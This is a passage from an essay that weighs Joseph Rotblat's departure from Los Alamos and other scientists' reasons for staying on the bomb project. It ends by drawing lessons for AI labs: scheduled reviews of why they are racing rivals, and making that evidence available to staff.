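The fourth check, on motive, depends partly on Rotblat's own testimony. In his 1985 essay "Leaving the Bomb Project", he describes a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, said that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. This shocked Rotblat because the Soviet Union was then an ally losing thousands of people a day. In the extract published as *Rotblat Account*, he writes that when it was evident the Germans had given up their bomb project, "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be".

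Rotblat also asked why others who had joined out of fear of Germany did not leave. Most often they cited scientific curiosity. They wanted to see whether the calculations were right, and would leave debate about the bomb's use until after the test. Others would put off that debate until peace came, because they thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

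Historians have questioned parts of his story. *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) relays an argument by Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that the project pushed Rotblat out. Groves was quarrelling with the British over French scientists who wanted to return to Paris, and James Chadwick, who headed the British team, could simplify matters by removing staff who weren't British. Rotblat had kept his Polish citizenship. His wife was trapped in Poland, and he admitted that his account left out personal matters that were not unimportant. Groves's biographer, Stan Norris, commented that Rotblat stayed for eight months after the dinner. That makes the Alsos findings a likelier cause than Groves's remark, and Rotblat said the same in emails described by The New York Review of Books.

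Brown later concluded, in *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (2025), that the departure was "far more complicated" than Rotblat's account "but no less noble". That seems fair. Chadwick may have been glad to lose a man who already wanted to go. Rotblat's argument in the essay, that his reason for building the bomb had gone, is sound whether or not it was his only motive for leaving.

The most credible part of his testimony is unflattering to him. He told the National Security Archive that he doubted the German danger as soon as he reached Los Alamos, because he could see how enormous an effort the bomb required, even from an America undamaged by the war. Everyone else there could see the same evidence. He kept working for most of a year in case the Germans found a shortcut.

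### The best case for staying

Many who stayed may not have known that the premise had failed. According to Norris, Groves tried to limit the news from Alsos to keep the scientists working. Franck and colleagues wrote in June 1945 that they had lived in "constant apprehension" of German achievements until the last day of the European war. Even Groves couldn't rule out a German weapon until April 1945, when Allied troops found most of the roughly 1,200 tons of uranium ore that Germany had seized in Belgium, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission* (2014).

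The Allies were also still at war with Japan and planned to invade the island of Kyushu on 1 November 1945 (Omnilogy, *The Atomic Bombings Reconsidered*, 2020). The scientists knew how cruelly Japan treated its prisoners, and each month of fighting killed soldiers on both sides and civilians across occupied Asia. A physicist who had joined to stop Hitler could honestly decide that ending this war was an equally good reason to continue. Some were also thinking about future wars. Edward Teller, who declined to sign Szilard's petition, thought that using the bomb in combat might be the best way to convince people that another war would be fatal.

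These are serious arguments, but they differ from the one that brought the scientists to Los Alamos. CERN Courier notes that it was common knowledge there that Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb, so "better us than them" did not apply to Japan. The new case was for using the bomb first, on a country that had none, and it needed its own examination, including whether the bomb would end the war sooner than other means and how it would affect relations with the Soviet Union.

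Few people at Los Alamos made that examination. Robert Wilson, who led the group Rotblat worked in, said long afterwards that he couldn't understand why he had not stopped to consider leaving when Germany fell. The idea, he recalled, was simply not in the air. So the verdict on a typical scientist changes roughly like this:

| Date | What the scientist could know | Verdict on joining or continuing |
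|---|---|---|
| 1941 | Germany has the physicists and a head start, and nobody knows its progress | Joining is reasonable, and may be brave |
| Spring 1944 | A bomb takes a vast effort, and Germany is losing the war | Continuing is reasonable for someone who has started to ask questions |
| December 1944 | Germany has no bomb within reach, for those who have heard | Continuing needs a new reason |
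| May 1945 | Germany has surrendered, as everyone knows | Continuing without asking again is hard to defend |

Someone who did ask again in May 1945, and stayed because of Japan, may have been as conscientious as Rotblat.

### Other options and their price

On the fifth check, the scientists had more choices than building the bomb or leaving it to Hitler. Marnham mentions in *Shadow of the Bomb* that Max Born and Lise Meitner refused to have anything to do with it. Rotblat left the project, moved into medical physics and spent decades campaigning against nuclear weapons. Szilard stayed and objected from inside. His original reason for building the bomb was to deter Germany, and he held to it when the project's goal shifted to striking Japan, though he can look like a man who changed his mind.

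The Franck committee's case for waiting didn't depend on trusting other countries. If an international agreement on nuclear weapons was possible, a surprise attack would destroy the trust it needed. If not, the first use would start an arms race, so the United States should delay it and extend its lead. The argument is weakest on the harm waiting could do while the war went on. The committee doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will, but Japan surrendered six days after Nagasaki. Historians disagree about how much of this was due to the bombs and how much to the Soviet declaration of war.

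The sixth check is what people did when restraint required a sacrifice. The government sensibly created Alsos, which tested the project's main premise. But nobody had decided beforehand what to do if the result was negative, so the test wasn't a stopping rule, and Makhijani concludes that the finding "made no difference". By then stopping was politically risky. A War Department official remarked that if the project succeeded Congress wouldn't investigate it, and that if it failed Congress would investigate nothing else. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran war mobilisation, warned Roosevelt of "relentless investigation and criticism" if it failed.

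Individuals who held back also suffered for it. Security officers showed Rotblat's superior a file accusing Rotblat of spying for the Soviets. They conceded that the file was worthless, but forbade Rotblat to tell colleagues why he was leaving. *Groves Seeks Evidence, July 4, 1945* documents that Groves was looking for evidence to charge Szilard under the Espionage Act. Both scientists showed some courage, though Rotblat may also have had other reasons for leaving.

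### What carries over to AI

The comparison with AI has limits. The bomb was a wartime state project, so one government could have ordered it to stop. A scientist who objected could only leave or protest. An AI company can stop its own work, but it can't stop its competitors. Its founders also own shares, which gives them a financial motive the physicists didn't have.

The physicists were worried about one specific enemy, Germany, and soldiers could eventually search its laboratories and read its letters. If an AI lab says only that "someone" will build dangerous AI, no such search could disprove the claim. If the lab names its rivals, their progress is in one way easier to check than Germany's was, because AI companies release their models, while the Germans published nothing about their progress.

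Many of the bomb scientists had an excuse that AI researchers mostly lack, because their work was secret. Rotblat couldn't explain himself to his colleagues, whereas Coxon could tell the public why he was leaving Anthropic.

The bomb was also meant to destroy, while AI has many peaceful uses, so a lab whose premise fails may still have good reasons to build some kinds of AI. But the differences don't all favour the labs. The physicists hoped the bomb would deter an enemy without being used, since a government can keep a bomb in storage. Superintelligence offers no similar hope, because an AI system that its makers can't control protects nobody.

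Some lessons still apply despite these differences. People who build a dangerous thing for a good purpose may not control how it is used. Their work can also help the rivals they fear, either through theft or by proving that the thing is possible. A careful lab therefore has to count security among its safety measures.

The most useful lesson is to recheck the premise on a schedule set in advance. Rotblat's colleagues meant to think about the bomb, but some planned to wait until after the test and others until after the war, and by then it was too late to affect the decision. AI researchers can likewise put off the question until after the next model. Scheduled reviews, perhaps every six months and before any large training run, would prevent that delay.

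The review should ask which rival the lab fears, what the evidence now shows about that rival, and whether the lab would start the work today for its remaining reasons. Staff need to see the evidence, because Groves could keep people building by controlling what they heard. If the original reason has failed, work on stronger models should stop until someone has made a new case and others have tested it. A change of rival should trigger the same review, because it changes both the premise and the evidence for it. Altman's 2015 email was about Google, and developers now often point to China.
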